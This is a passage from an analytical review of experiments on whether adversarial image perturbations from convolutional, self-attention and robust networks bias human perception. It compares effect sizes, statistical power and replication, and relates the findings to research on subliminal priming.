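Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether the kind of network matters. Convolutional networks slide small filters across a picture, whereas self-attention networks cut it into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. They built one ensemble of each kind, both trained on the same photographs and almost equally accurate on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%).

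Experiment 5 had 396 people compare two versions of a photograph, one perturbed using each ensemble. Both were altered by up to 16 levels toward the same class, which was absent from the photograph. People chose the self-attention version as more like the target 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance (d = 0.91), a much larger effect than in Experiments 2–4.

The difference was much smaller in a separate test where people compared perturbations toward two different targets, as in Experiment 4, with both perturbations coming from the same ensemble. People chose in the direction of the perturbation on 52.5% of trials with the self-attention ensemble and 51.5% with the convolutional one, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.062).

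These results are hard to reconcile if both tests measure only resemblance to the target. Suppose a perturbation toward one class does not affect how much a picture resembles the other. By the earlier formula for side-by-side comparisons, rates of 52.5% and 51.5% then imply that people should prefer the self-attention version about 51% of the time. Tripling both effects, to allow for a larger budget in Experiment 5, would raise this to only 53%, but the observed rate was between 60% and 63%.

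People may therefore have preferred the self-attention versions partly for reasons unrelated to the target. A general preference for one picture cancels out when people are asked about each of two targets, but Experiment 5 had only one target per pair. Someone who always chose the picture with more visible structure would have strongly favoured the self-attention versions. Veerabadran and colleagues found no credible evidence that the two versions differed in brightness or contrast, but this does not rule out a preference for structure.

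Their analysis of edges fits this interpretation. They smoothed each perturbation with a filter that removes noise but keeps strong edges, ran an edge detector, and counted the short edge segments it found. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges (d = 0.68), and people tended to prefer whichever perturbation in a pair had more (ρ = 0.16). The correlation is weak, though few answers per pair would make any such correlation look weaker. More importantly, the method counts every edge equally, whether or not it belongs to a recognizable feature such as a cat's ear.

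Veerabadran and colleagues suggested that self-attention networks are closer to human vision because they rely more on shape. They tested this with pictures that give objects misleading textures, and found a shape bias of 46.9% for self-attention networks and 41.7% for convolutional networks, a modest difference in the expected direction. The self-attention networks also coped better with noisy pictures, so the comparison doesn't establish that shape is the reason for people's preference.

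Since both kinds of network influenced people, Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that people and networks are sensitive to the same "higher-order statistics of natural images". These are relations among many pixels, such as a line that continues across a picture, rather than simple properties such as average brightness. The conclusion is reasonable but too broad to settle whether the perturbations contain unnoticed regularities or faint features of the target, because a patch of fur and a whole ear are both relations among many pixels.

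### Predictive features that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that perturbations fool networks by changing patterns that really do predict an object's class. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to a picture x, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is 1. If the two possible classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when

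E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over pictures. In other words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is robust if it still predicts the class after an attacker makes the most harmful change δ within the budget:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Useful features that fail this condition are non-robust. Standard training rewards accuracy alone, so a network has no reason to avoid them.

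To test whether non-robust features are enough to recognise objects, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly until a standard network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled, with dogs called trucks, for example. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained on the relabelled photographs still classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

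In a stricter version of the experiment, every photograph of a given class received the same wrong label. A network that learned only from the visible objects would have misclassified every ordinary photograph. The networks still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes. This also helps explain transfer between networks, since networks that learn from similar photographs are likely to learn similar non-robust features.

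The theory leaves open whether these features affect people. Ilyas and colleagues call them incomprehensible to humans, but their definition depends on a limit on pixel changes and does not mention human perception. Human vision might give these features a little weight, in which case people would follow tiny perturbations slightly more often than chance without knowing why, as they did in a 2023 experiment.

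Later work supports parts of the theory and limits others. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the relabelling test to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead standard networks even on unaltered photographs. Menn and colleagues suggest another explanation for part of the relabelling result, that the perturbations contain features people could recognise if noise did not hide them.

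Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, networks that learned from labels achieved 64.5% of their usual accuracy when trained only on non-robust features. Networks that learned without labels, by matching different versions of the same picture, achieved 7.4% of theirs, and diffusion models 14.1%. With robust features, all three achieved at least 77%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. But they had extracted the features from networks trained on labels, which may have favoured learning from labels.

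People learn to see largely without labels. If Li and colleagues are right, people should therefore be much less sensitive than classifiers to non-robust features, as the 2023 experiments found. The argument is only indirect, because Li and colleagues did not test people.

Some perturbations exploit quirks of a single network instead of patterns in the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these "adversarial bugs". They compared each attacked network with four copies trained from different random starting points. Under tight limits on perturbation size, a sizeable share of the successful perturbations barely affected the copies. Under looser limits, most perturbations changed features that the copies also used.

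Bugs were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues cropped, rotated or recoloured images with perturbations designed not to transfer, the attacked network returned to the correct answer about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary perturbations with a budget of 16 levels kept their effect about 95% of the time. The Google experiments probably filtered out most bugs, because they attacked several networks at once and, in 2023, also rotated and shifted the images while computing the perturbations. Even their smallest perturbations are thus more likely than those from a single network to contain something people could use.

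### Why robust gradients are readable

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that the gradients of robust networks are readable because robust training makes networks ignore small pixel changes that people also ignore.

Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for two classes whose features follow normal distributions. Suppose pictures vary in a pronounced feature and a faint one. The class averages are +1 and −1 for the pronounced feature, with a variance of 1, and +0.1 and −0.1 for the faint one, with a variance of 0.01. The two features are equally informative, because each class average is one standard deviation from the midpoint.

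The most accurate classifier weights each quality by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 for the pronounced quality and 10 for the faint one. Its gradient therefore points mostly toward the faint quality, at about 79° to the line between the class averages. Robust training has roughly the same effect as adding variance to both qualities. If the added variance is 1, the weights become 0.5 and about 0.1, and the angle falls to about 5°. Following the gradient then mainly changes the pronounced quality.

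Menn and colleagues offer another explanation. Robust training favours small gradients, which removes noise and spreads the weights more evenly. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, weights of 3 and −1 give the same score as weights of 1 and 1. But the uneven weights give a larger gradient, because their squares add up to 10 rather than 2. Robust training therefore leads to the even weights, which make it easier to see that both pixels belong to the same shape. Averaging over many networks may make perturbations more readable in a similar way.

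### Unnoticed, meaningless or recognisable

A perturbation can be unnoticed, noticed but meaningless, or recognisable as part of the target. Researchers often call small perturbations imperceptible without testing whether people notice them. McNeal, Deb and Murty (2025), in *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, called changes of 3 levels imperceptible but reported no such test in their conference abstract.

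In Redgrave and Czajka's 2025 survey of altered bird photographs, participants usually missed changes of 2 levels but spotted most changes of 4, so 3 levels is close to the limit of what people notice. The participants had seen examples beforehand and were looking for alterations, so casual viewers would probably notice fewer.

The survey's design also makes the exact rates hard to interpret. Each person saw five versions of each of ten photographs, and only one version of each was unaltered, so someone who always answered "altered" would have been counted as spotting every perturbation. But this habit cannot explain why the rates rose with the budget. Seeing the same bird several times may also have helped people notice changes.

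Whether people notice a change depends on more than the pixel budget. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six methods that recolour or regenerate parts of a picture without any such limit. They had 346 people rate pictures from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". None of the methods produced pictures that passed as unmodified. For the three recolouring methods, altered pictures scored between −1.1 and −1.7 on average, compared with about 0.9 to 1.0 for real ones. Fazlija and colleagues note that failing to find a difference does not prove that a change is imperceptible, so they require evidence that the average ratings differ by no more than 0.2 points.

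People may notice a perturbation without making sense of it. Elsayed and colleagues note that the perturbation in the famous panda picture has no recognisable structure even when magnified. The averaged perturbations of Menn and colleagues were easy to recognise when magnified and shown alone, but at their original strength over a photograph they might have looked like noise or gone unnoticed. Whether people recognise a feature therefore depends on its strength and surroundings, as well as on whether the perturbation contains it.

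### Which explanation fits which budget

Regularities that people do not notice best explain the effect of perturbations of 2 levels. Changes this small can hardly contain a hidden object, and most people miss them, so people probably do not recognise a cat in them. However, the 2023 results do not rule out that people sometimes use a faint trace of fur or an edge.

Between 4 and 16 levels, people can often see that something has changed, and it becomes more plausible that the perturbations contain features of the target. Elsayed and colleagues thought that a change of 8 levels made a cat in one image look more like a dog, although they had chosen a cat that already resembled a dog. Experiment 5 suggests that visible structure influences people at 16 levels, but it does not suggest that they recognise the target in that structure.

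At the 32 to 40 levels used in 2018, damage to the image probably explains some of the extra errors on cats and dogs, while some cue to the target, whether or not observers recognised it, probably explains the answers to altered airplanes.

Recognisable features are clearly the best explanation for the effect of strong perturbations from robust networks. A perturbation has to change the image in a way that people can interpret, as well as being large, since equally large perturbations from a standard network did not steer people toward the target.

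Magnifying the 2-level perturbations from 2023 and showing them without the photographs would help determine whether they contain faint features of the target. If people could name the target class, the perturbations would contain recognisable features normally too weak to see. If they could not, the cue might be a more abstract regularity, or one that appears only in combination with the photograph. Showing the magnified perturbations on their original photographs as well would help distinguish these two possibilities.

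## How large the effects are and whether they replicate

Perturbations made with standard networks typically shift people's choices by 2 to 7 percentage points, while those made with robust networks can shift them by more than 50. The small shifts are very unlikely to be due to chance, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from one group at Google, and no independent group appears to have published a replication.

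### The main results side by side

| Task | Exposure | Budget | Networks | People | Chance or baseline | Result | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues: name the object, two options | 63 or 71 ms, masked | 32 levels | Ten standard | 38 | Errors with flipped perturbation | 4 to 9 points more errors | 0.66 or 0.47 |
| The same, both options wrong | 63 or 71 ms, masked | 40 levels | Ten standard | Up to 38 | 50% | Above 50% | – |
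| Zhou and Firestone: guess the machine's label, two options | Unlimited | No limit | One standard | 200 | 50% | 74.2% | – |
| Veerabadran and colleagues: name the cat or dog | Unlimited | 32 levels | Ten standard | 50 | 8.9% errors with flipped perturbation | 13.5% errors | 0.45 |
| Experiment 4: which picture looks more like the target | Unlimited | 2 levels | Six standard | 389 | 50% | 52% | 0.18 |
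| Experiment 4, all budgets | Unlimited | 2 to 16 levels | Six standard | 389 | 50% | 55% to 57% | About 0.57 |
| Gaziv and colleagues: name the animal, nine options | 200 ms, no mask | ℓ2 of 30 | One standard | 119 | About 11% | No pull toward the target | – |
| The same | 200 ms, no mask | ℓ2 of 30 | One robust | 119 | About 11% | 60% chose the target | – |
| Reznik and colleagues: choose between two networks' answers | Unlimited | No limit | Four robust | 60 | 50% | 48.6% to 51.3% | – |

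A dash means the researchers gave no Cohen's d. The rates are hard to compare because the tasks differ so much. Choosing the one correct option from nine 60% of the time is a much stronger effect than guessing a machine's label from two options 74% of the time. Comparing d across studies is also difficult, because it depends on how many questions each person answered.

### Detecting two extra answers in a hundred

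Each participant in Experiment 4 probably answered 24 questions at 2 levels. Someone who guesses on all of them will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 24) ≈ 0.10,

or 10 percentage points. If everyone had a true bias of 2 points and their scores differed only by luck, d would be 0.02 / 0.10, or about 0.20. The reported value is 0.18, so luck could account for nearly all the differences between people's scores at this budget.

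With 960 questions per person at the same budget, chance would add only 1.6 points of spread and d would be about 1.2, even though the pictures would influence people no more than before. People probably also differ in how strongly the perturbations affect them, and extra questions cannot remove those differences. If their true biases had a standard deviation of 4 points, d would be 0.18 with 24 questions and 0.46 with 960. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, but here d depends on the length of the test as much as on the strength of the perturbation.

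An experiment's power is its chance of finding a significant result when the effect is real. To have 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, an experiment needs roughly

n = (2.8 / d)²

people, which is about 240 for a d of 0.18. With 100 people, the power is only about 44%, so an exact repeat of that size would fail more often than it succeeded. With 389 people, it is about 94%. Veerabadran and colleagues did not calculate their sample size in advance but chose it to match earlier studies. They had about 100 people for each pair of classes, which is too few to test any one pair reliably at 2 levels. Their finding that every pair produced a bias comes from all four budgets together.

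The effect is much easier to detect across all budgets, because the larger perturbations work better and each person contributes four times as many answers. The paper reports an F statistic for this test, which can be converted to d with √(F/n). This gives 0.57 for Experiment 4 and about 0.6 for Experiments 2 and 3. Fewer than 30 people would be enough to repeat any of these experiments with 80% power.

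These figures also suggest that people differ by more than chance would produce. In Experiment 4, an average bias of 6 points and a d of 0.57 imply a standard deviation of about 10.5 points between people's scores. Chance over 96 questions would produce a standard deviation of only about 5 points, which leaves about 9 points for true differences (subtracting variances). If those differences follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of people had no bias toward the networks' choice or a slight bias against it. Some may have understood the strange question differently, and some may have seen less effective pictures.

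### Two effect sizes for the 2018 experiment

For the 2018 experiment, the researchers recruited 38 people from their own institute who were not involved in the team's projects. Many did the task with more than one pair of image classes, which produced 91 scores. Veerabadran and colleagues reanalysed these scores in 2023, comparing each person's error rates on adversarial and flipped images, and reported a t statistic of 4.463 and a d of 0.66.

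That d equals t × √(2/91), the formula for comparing two separate groups of 91 people. But the same people saw both kinds of image, and the usual formula for paired scores, t/√91, gives 0.47. The researchers used the paired formula in the untimed check on cats and dogs, which gave a d of 0.45. The published figures therefore make the effect look about 50% larger with brief exposures than with unlimited time, but most of that difference comes from the change of formula. Similarly, the d of 0.68 reported for the edges in self-attention perturbations falls to 0.48 with the paired formula.

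The lower figure, a paired d of 0.47, fits the participants' results well. If the differences in accuracy are normally distributed, it implies that 68% of participants should score worse on adversarial images than on flipped ones, and 61 of the 91 (67%) did. A paired d of 0.66 would imply 75%.

The 91 scores are also not independent, because one unusually susceptible person may have contributed three of them. In the worst case, where each person's difference is identical for every pair of classes, the t statistic would fall to about 2.7 or 2.8, which is still significant (p about 0.01). Repeated scores from the same people therefore cannot explain the average effect.

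The results for individual pairs are weaker than they first appeared. Elsayed and colleagues calculated their 2018 p-values over all trials, but they also reported how many participants were less accurate on adversarial images than on images with the perturbation flipped. If flipping made no difference, each participant would be equally likely to do worse on either kind of image. A sign test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of counts at least as uneven as those reported.

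| Classes | p over all trials | People less accurate on adversarial images | p from a sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | Below 0.001 | 22 of 35 | 0.18 |
| Spiders and snakes | 0.05 | 16 of 24 | 0.15 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | Below 0.001 | 23 of 32 | 0.02 |

A test over all trials gives someone who completed 950 trials almost seven times the weight of someone who completed 140. One person's habits affect all of their answers, so 950 answers from one person are less informative than one answer each from 950 people, but the test assumes they are equally informative. The sign test avoids this problem but ignores how much worse each person did, so it can easily miss a real effect. The experiment is best read as showing an effect on average across the three pairs, but not convincingly for each pair. None of the three reviewers of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues raised this issue,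 and one wrote that experimental psychophysics was outside their field.

The size of the 2018 effect is also somewhat uncertain because the paper only plots the accuracies. Menn and colleagues put the drop in accuracy at about 10%. Wichmann and Geirhos, in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), put accuracy before any perturbation at around 75%.

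### Pictures are a sample too

Experimenters want their results to apply to new pictures as well as new people. Suppose an experiment uses ten pictures, and everyone follows the perturbation on one of them and guesses on the rest. The overall rate of following the perturbation is 55%, and with a thousand participants the p-value will be tiny. But if a new set of ten pictures didn't include one like it, the effect would disappear however many people took part.

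Reznik and colleagues accounted for this with a two-factor bootstrap. They randomly resampled their 60 participants, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and did the same with the pictures. They then recalculated every score, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the scores varied.

The uncertainty was much larger than the number of answers would suggest, because people largely agreed about each picture, so ten judgements of it gave little more information than one. Each network had 504 pictures that targeted it, each judged ten times, which gave 5,040 answers. If these had been independent, the 95% interval around a score of 50% would have been about 1.4 points either way. The actual intervals were about 4 points either way, such as 47.3% to 55.3% for ResNet-101. With complete agreement, the interval would have been about 4.4 points either way, the same as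 for 504 independent answers. The experiment could not have detected a two-point bias, though it was not designed to.

Gaziv and colleagues resampled both people and images to calculate their intervals, but the main tests by Veerabadran and colleagues treat only people as a sample. Veerabadran and colleagues did examine individual pictures, for instance by checking that the effect did not come from a few extreme ones, but this does not show how much the average effect would vary with a new set of pictures. The pictures do seem to differ in strength, since they found that some influenced separate groups of participants.

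A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The analysis of Experiment 4 covered 1,536 altered pictures, so if they were split equally among the four budgets, 384 had a budget of 2 levels. The two-point bias at that budget was 3.45 times its standard error when people, but not pictures, were treated as a random sample. If the true bias varied between pictures with a standard deviation of 10 points, the ratio would fall to about 2.6, which is still significant. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it would fall to about 1.7 and no longer be significant, but such large variation seems unlikely for changes that people mostly fail to notice. The average bias over all four budgets would remain clearly significant in either case.

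The researchers have posted participants' responses on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. If the files identify the person and the picture for each response, anyone could run this analysis properly by fitting a model with random effects for both person and picture.

### What has and has not been repeated

Experiment 1 in the 2023 paper by Veerabadran and colleagues is the 2018 experiment itself, so it does not count as a replication. All seven of the 2018 researchers also worked on the 2023 paper.

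The Google group has repeated its own side-by-side result. The bias at a perturbation of 2 levels was significant in three experiments with nearly 400 people each, after correction for testing several perturbation sizes. The bias also appeared with two other ensembles, in a version of Experiment 4 with about 380 people. These repeats are good evidence that the result didn't come from a lucky sample, but weaker evidence against a flaw common to all the experiments, such as telling participants that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's.

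As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the 2018 or 2023 experiments, successful or failed. Failed replications are often harder to publish, so the lack of published failures is not strong evidence that the effect is easy to reproduce. Neither Google paper mentions a preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and analyses before they collect data. This matters most for secondary findings, such as the 2018 response times, because the researchers could have looked for many different patterns. It matters less for the main bias, because the networks determined in advance which choice would count as following the perturbation.

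Several other experiments with altered pictures tested whether people notice the changes. Their results cannot confirm or contradict the Google findings, because someone may miss a change and still lean slightly toward the target, or notice it and not lean at all. Redgrave and Czajka asked people whether the pictures looked altered, as did Fazlija and colleagues. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, asked 50 people whether two pictures were completely identical. Some of the pictures had tiny perturbations designed to change the responses of neurons in the visual cortex. For perturbations of size 1, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

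Dujmović and colleagues, an independent group, retested the label-guessing experiments and found weak agreement that depended heavily on the options and pictures. The closest repeat of the strong effect of robust networks is by Talbot and colleagues, who used similar perturbations to make animals easier to recognise. Gaziv and DiCarlo also took part in that work, and it did not test whether people would name a wrong animal. The 60% rate therefore also has not been independently repeated, but an effect that large is much less likely than a small one to be due to chance or a subtle flaw in the procedure.

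### Why Google found an effect and MIT did not

The Google group found that perturbations from standard networks biased observers toward the target class even at 2 levels, whereas Gaziv and colleagues, at MIT, found no such bias at about 20 levels. The MIT experiment would probably have missed an effect of the size that Google found, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

In the nine-option MIT task, people probably chose any particular wrong animal about 1.5% of the time when the photograph was unaltered. At Google's larger budgets, people followed the perturbation about 57% of the time, odds of 57 to 43, or 1.33. If a perturbation from a standard network also multiplied the odds of choosing the target by 1.33 in the MIT task, people would choose the target about 2.0% of the time instead of 1.5%.

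Telling those two rates apart with 80% power would take more than 10,000 answers in each condition. If each of the 119 participants completed one session of 100 main trials, there would be 11,900 answers in total, spread across several networks and many budgets. Detecting the 2-level effect, where the odds were only 52 to 48, would take well over 100,000 answers in each condition with the MIT task. When images are shown side by side, about 4,900 independent answers are enough to detect the same effect, and Experiment 4 had about 9,300 answers at that budget.

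The MIT group's perturbations may also have been weaker. The group computed them on a single ResNet-50, whereas the Google group used ensembles and, in 2023, random transformations of the picture. Both techniques greatly improve transfer to other networks. They plausibly strengthen the effect on people too, but neither group compared single networks with ensembles in an experiment on people.

Gaziv and colleagues did not think their result contradicted earlier work. They found a weak effect when they used the standard network only to push people away from the right answer. They wrote that this confirmed earlier reports, including the 2018 experiment, that people are only very weakly sensitive to such perturbations. To find out which difference matters more, researchers could show the MIT perturbations side by side with no time limit, and the Google perturbations in the nine-option task.

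The odds also allow a rough comparison of standard and robust networks. Images from the robust network raised the rate at which observers chose the target from about 1.5% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by about 100. Images from the Google ensembles multiplied the odds by about 1.3 at the larger budgets. The largest of these budgets has nearly the same ℓ2 norm as the MIT budget. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but no plausible correction would close such a large gap.

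### Bananas and crocodiles

Wichmann and Geirhos propose a much harder test in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* They conjecture that no tiny perturbation can make people see a crocodile in a photograph of bananas, although such perturbations easily fool a standard ResNet-50. To prove them wrong, a researcher would have to fool people while changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its range, or about 2.5 levels. Participants would look straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile".

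They consider the 2018 experiment too easy a test, because people often misclassified even unaltered photographs and the classes resembled each other. Both points fairly limit what we can conclude from the extra errors. The criticism applies less well to the trials in which both options were wrong, because there the perturbation influenced people's answers even for pictures of unrelated things, such as airplanes. But participants in those trials could not give the right answer, which the proposed test would allow.

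None of the later experiments meets all the conditions either. Gaziv and colleagues used a suitable exposure and offered the correct answer, but their perturbations were about eight times too large. Veerabadran and colleagues used perturbations of only 2 levels, but asked people to compare two pictures rather than name one.

The 52% result is far from refuting the conjecture. By the earlier formula for side-by-side comparisons, it corresponds to a shift in the evidence of about 0.07 standard deviations. If a clear photograph favours "banana" by four standard deviations, the perturbation would have to shift the evidence more than fifty times as far before half the viewers answered "crocodile".

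## Subliminal priming and the claim that altered images could sway people

Even if no tiny perturbation can make people mistake bananas for a crocodile, a weak effect might matter if it reached enough people. Veerabadran and colleagues warned in 2023 that someone might use perturbations in everyday settings to bias what people perceive or choose, and that an effect too weak to matter for one person could still be reliable across a population. They compared it to priming, in which one stimulus influences how people respond to a later one, often without their realizing what caused the effect.

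They also pointed out two differences. A viewer may mistake a perturbation for noise, and a network can compute one automatically for a chosen target, which would make it easy to alter pictures on a very large scale. They had not tested any such practical use.

Research on subliminal priming is questionable support for the claim that altered images could sway people. Psychologists have disputed for decades whether stimuli that people do not consciously perceive can influence them, and some of the best-known evidence has not held up. But the dispute has produced good methods for testing such claims.

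### A hoax and some iced tea

In September 1957, James Vicary, a market researcher, told a press conference that he had secretly flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in New Jersey for six weeks. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, each flash lasted three milliseconds, and Vicary claimed that popcorn sales had risen by 58% and soda sales by 18%. Britain and Australia banned subliminal advertising, which uses messages too brief or faint for people to perceive consciously.

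Vicary never published a proper report. In 1962 he admitted that his company had done no research beyond what it needed to file a patent. In *Subliminal Messages*, Vokey dates the supposed study to 1956 and says the flashes lasted a third of a millisecond, so even the basic details of the story vary.

In a real test in 1958, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Call now" 352 times during a popular television programme, and telephone calls did not increase. Of the roughly 500 viewers who wrote in, almost half said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty, but none guessed the message.

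In a 1991 experiment, the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and others gave 237 people music cassettes with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-confidence, and deliberately mislabelled half of the cassettes. After five weeks neither memory nor self-confidence had improved, but people tended to report whichever improvement they had expected. Such reports are therefore poor evidence that a hidden message worked.

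Later experiments on brand choice had more success. Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus flashed the words "Lipton Ice", a brand of iced tea, for 23 milliseconds at a time while people did a computer task. The participants then chose between that tea and mineral water. In a second experiment, more than 80% of thirsty people chose the tea after the flashes, compared with 30% of those who were not shown the brand name.

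One of the three researchers wrote the Scientific American article, which concludes that the message worked only on thirsty people. The article's figures do not quite fit this conclusion, because about half of the people who were not thirsty also chose the tea after the flashes, compared with 20% without them.

The effect on thirsty people is also suspiciously large. *Who does Red Bull give wings to* reports that subliminal persuasion has an average correlation of about r = 0.06 across many studies. If half the participants see a message and half of all participants choose the advertised drink, that correlation means 53% of those who saw the message choose the drink, compared with 47% of the others. The jump from 30% to 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, roughly eight times the average. Other groups should replicate an effect that large before anyone relies on it.

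The researchers themselves say the message needs a receptive audience. In a 2011 study, it influenced only thirsty people who liked the tea but did not drink it regularly. According to the Scientific American article, such hints also fade quickly, so an advertiser would have to deliver them shortly before people decide.

### Unseen causes and unnoticed influence

Veerabadran and colleagues cite a 2016 article by the psychologist John Bargh to support the broader claim that stimuli can influence people without their knowing it. Bargh was a leading figure in research on how primes affect social behaviour. Other psychologists could not reproduce the field's most famous result, that students walked more slowly after working with words about old age. Replication Index, a blog critical of this research, describes "the death of the priming paradigm" and says that many subliminal effects are hard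 to replicate.

Part of the problem is how researchers define "unconscious." Mind Hacks' *Problems with Bargh's definition of unconscious* (2014) explains that many researchers follow Bargh in counting an influence as unconscious if people did not report it at the time. But people may be fully aware of an influence that nobody asks them about. The post also objects to treating a difference between two groups' averages as a fact about how each person reasoned.

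A person can also notice a stimulus without noticing its influence. In one experiment, a British supermarket played French music on some days and German music on others. Shoppers more often chose wine from the country whose music was playing. Few could say afterwards whether they had heard any music, although they could have heard it clearly while shopping.

This distinction means that the political worry about altered photographs does not depend on whether people can see the perturbation. A visible speckle could sway someone who did not suspect its influence. The argument therefore needs evidence that altered pictures affect people's attitudes or decisions, which evidence that a perturbation is hard to see does not provide.

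### How psychologists test whether a prime was unseen

Researchers usually compare two tests. In a direct test, people answer questions about the prime itself, while an indirect test measures how the prime affects their response to something else. *Measuring unconscious cognition* sets out the traditional criterion, under which researchers conclude that people processed a prime unconsciously if their direct score is zero and the indirect effect is nonzero.

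Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *Number processing outside awareness*, repeated an influential experiment by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (1998). Participants saw random letters for 67 milliseconds, a number (the prime) for 42 milliseconds, more random letters for 67 milliseconds, and then a second number (the target). In the indirect test, they pressed a button as fast as they could to say whether the target was larger or smaller than 5. In the direct test, they saw the same sequences but judged the prime, taking as long as they liked.

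People responded 11 milliseconds faster on average when both numbers were on the same side of 5. When they judged the prime itself, they were right 54.1% of the time. By the standard reasoning, the prime had a clear effect although people could hardly see it, so they must have processed it unconsciously.

Zerweck and colleagues show why this does not follow. Newborn boys weigh about 100 grams more than newborn girls on average. Someone who guessed each baby's sex from its weight would be right only about 55% of the time, yet the average weights of 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls would differ significantly. Likewise, response times can differ significantly on average even when each trial carries very little information about the prime.

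To compare the two tests fairly, their results must be on the same scale. Zerweck and colleagues counted every response faster than a person's median as a guess that the two numbers were on the same side of 5. These guesses were right 55.3% of the time, which was not significantly better than the 54.1% in the direct test. When they made the primes easier to see, the direct test did better than the indirect one. Members of the group also reanalysed 15 influential priming studies, and in most of them the indirect test showed no greater sensitivity to the prime than the direct test.

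A direct test can also fail to detect awareness if it is too short. The 1998 experiment used six people in one direct test and seven in another. The groups scored 56% and 54%, neither significantly above chance. Zerweck and colleagues had 18 people give 256 answers each, and their score of 54.1% was clearly above chance.

Daniel Holender raised this objection in a 1986 review, arguing that the direct tests of the time were not sensitive enough to detect conscious perception (described in Greenwald and Draine, 1994, *Unnoticed subliminal influence*). Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996) recall that such critiques led to widespread scepticism.

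Greenwald, Klinger and Schuh (1995), in *Activation by Marginally Perceptible ("Subliminal") Stimuli*, tried to determine whether a prime can influence people who cannot perceive it, using data from 20 experiments on 2,026 people. They fitted a line relating each person's indirect effect (the prime's influence on their responses) to their direct score (how well they could perceive the prime). If the line is above zero where the direct score is zero, the prime seems to have influenced people who could not perceive it.

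Noise in the direct scores can produce the same result. Sensitivity is usually measured by d′, which is 0 for someone who can only guess. Suppose that priming depends entirely on awareness and equals 10 milliseconds times a person's true d′. If the average d′ is 0.3, average priming is 3 milliseconds. If half the variation in measured d′ is noise, the slope of the fitted line falls from 10 to 5, and its height at zero is 3 − 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 milliseconds, which could be mistaken for unconscious priming even though people with a true d′ of 0 show none.

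Noise on this scale does occur. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025), in *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming*, reanalysed five experiments in which masked words primed grammatical features such as noun or verb. Even in the best experiment, the direct scores had a reliability of only 0.49, so about half of the variation between people was noise.

They also pooled 16 experiments of this type from four studies. The average d′ for the supposedly unseen words was 0.11, significantly above zero. An experiment would have needed about 49 people to detect such an effect with 80% power, more than any of the 16 had.

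The best recent evidence for unconscious priming comes from *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* by Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026). They trained six participants to judge the direction of a briefly shown arrow, then collected at least 3,360 trials from each on both the direct and the indirect test. For three of the six, the arrow affected how quickly they responded to a second arrow more than their direct judgements could explain, but only when the second arrow followed very quickly. This conclusion assumes that the direct test was at least as sensitive as the indirect one.

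Unconscious priming may well be real, but in this experiment it only made key presses slightly faster or slower. Researchers still disagree about how deeply people process such primes. According to *Replication Unreliability in Psychology*, subliminal priming might reflect the meaning of the prime or just an automatic link between a stimulus and a response. For example, an arrow pointing left might prepare the left hand to press a key without affecting what the person thinks.

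### A direct test without an indirect one

People in the 2023 experiments had to say which of two omelette pictures looked more like a cat, so they were judging the same thing the hidden signal was about. That is much closer to a direct test than to an indirect one.

A d′ of 0.11 means about 52% correct for someone with no preference for either answer. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues took this score as evidence that the masked words had not been fully subliminal. Veerabadran and colleagues found the same 52% for perturbations of 2 levels and took it as evidence that a subtle signal influences perception.

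Both conclusions can be true. In each case, people picked up some information and could use it when asked. But this does not show that the altered images caused unconscious priming, because nobody compared people's direct judgements of the signal with its effect on some other response.

An above-chance score on a direct test does not prove awareness either. *Degree and Complexity of Non-conscious Emotional Information Processing* points out that a direct test is easy to interpret only if it measures all conscious processing and nothing else. If an unconscious influence can guide a guess, the test will overstate how much people are aware of.

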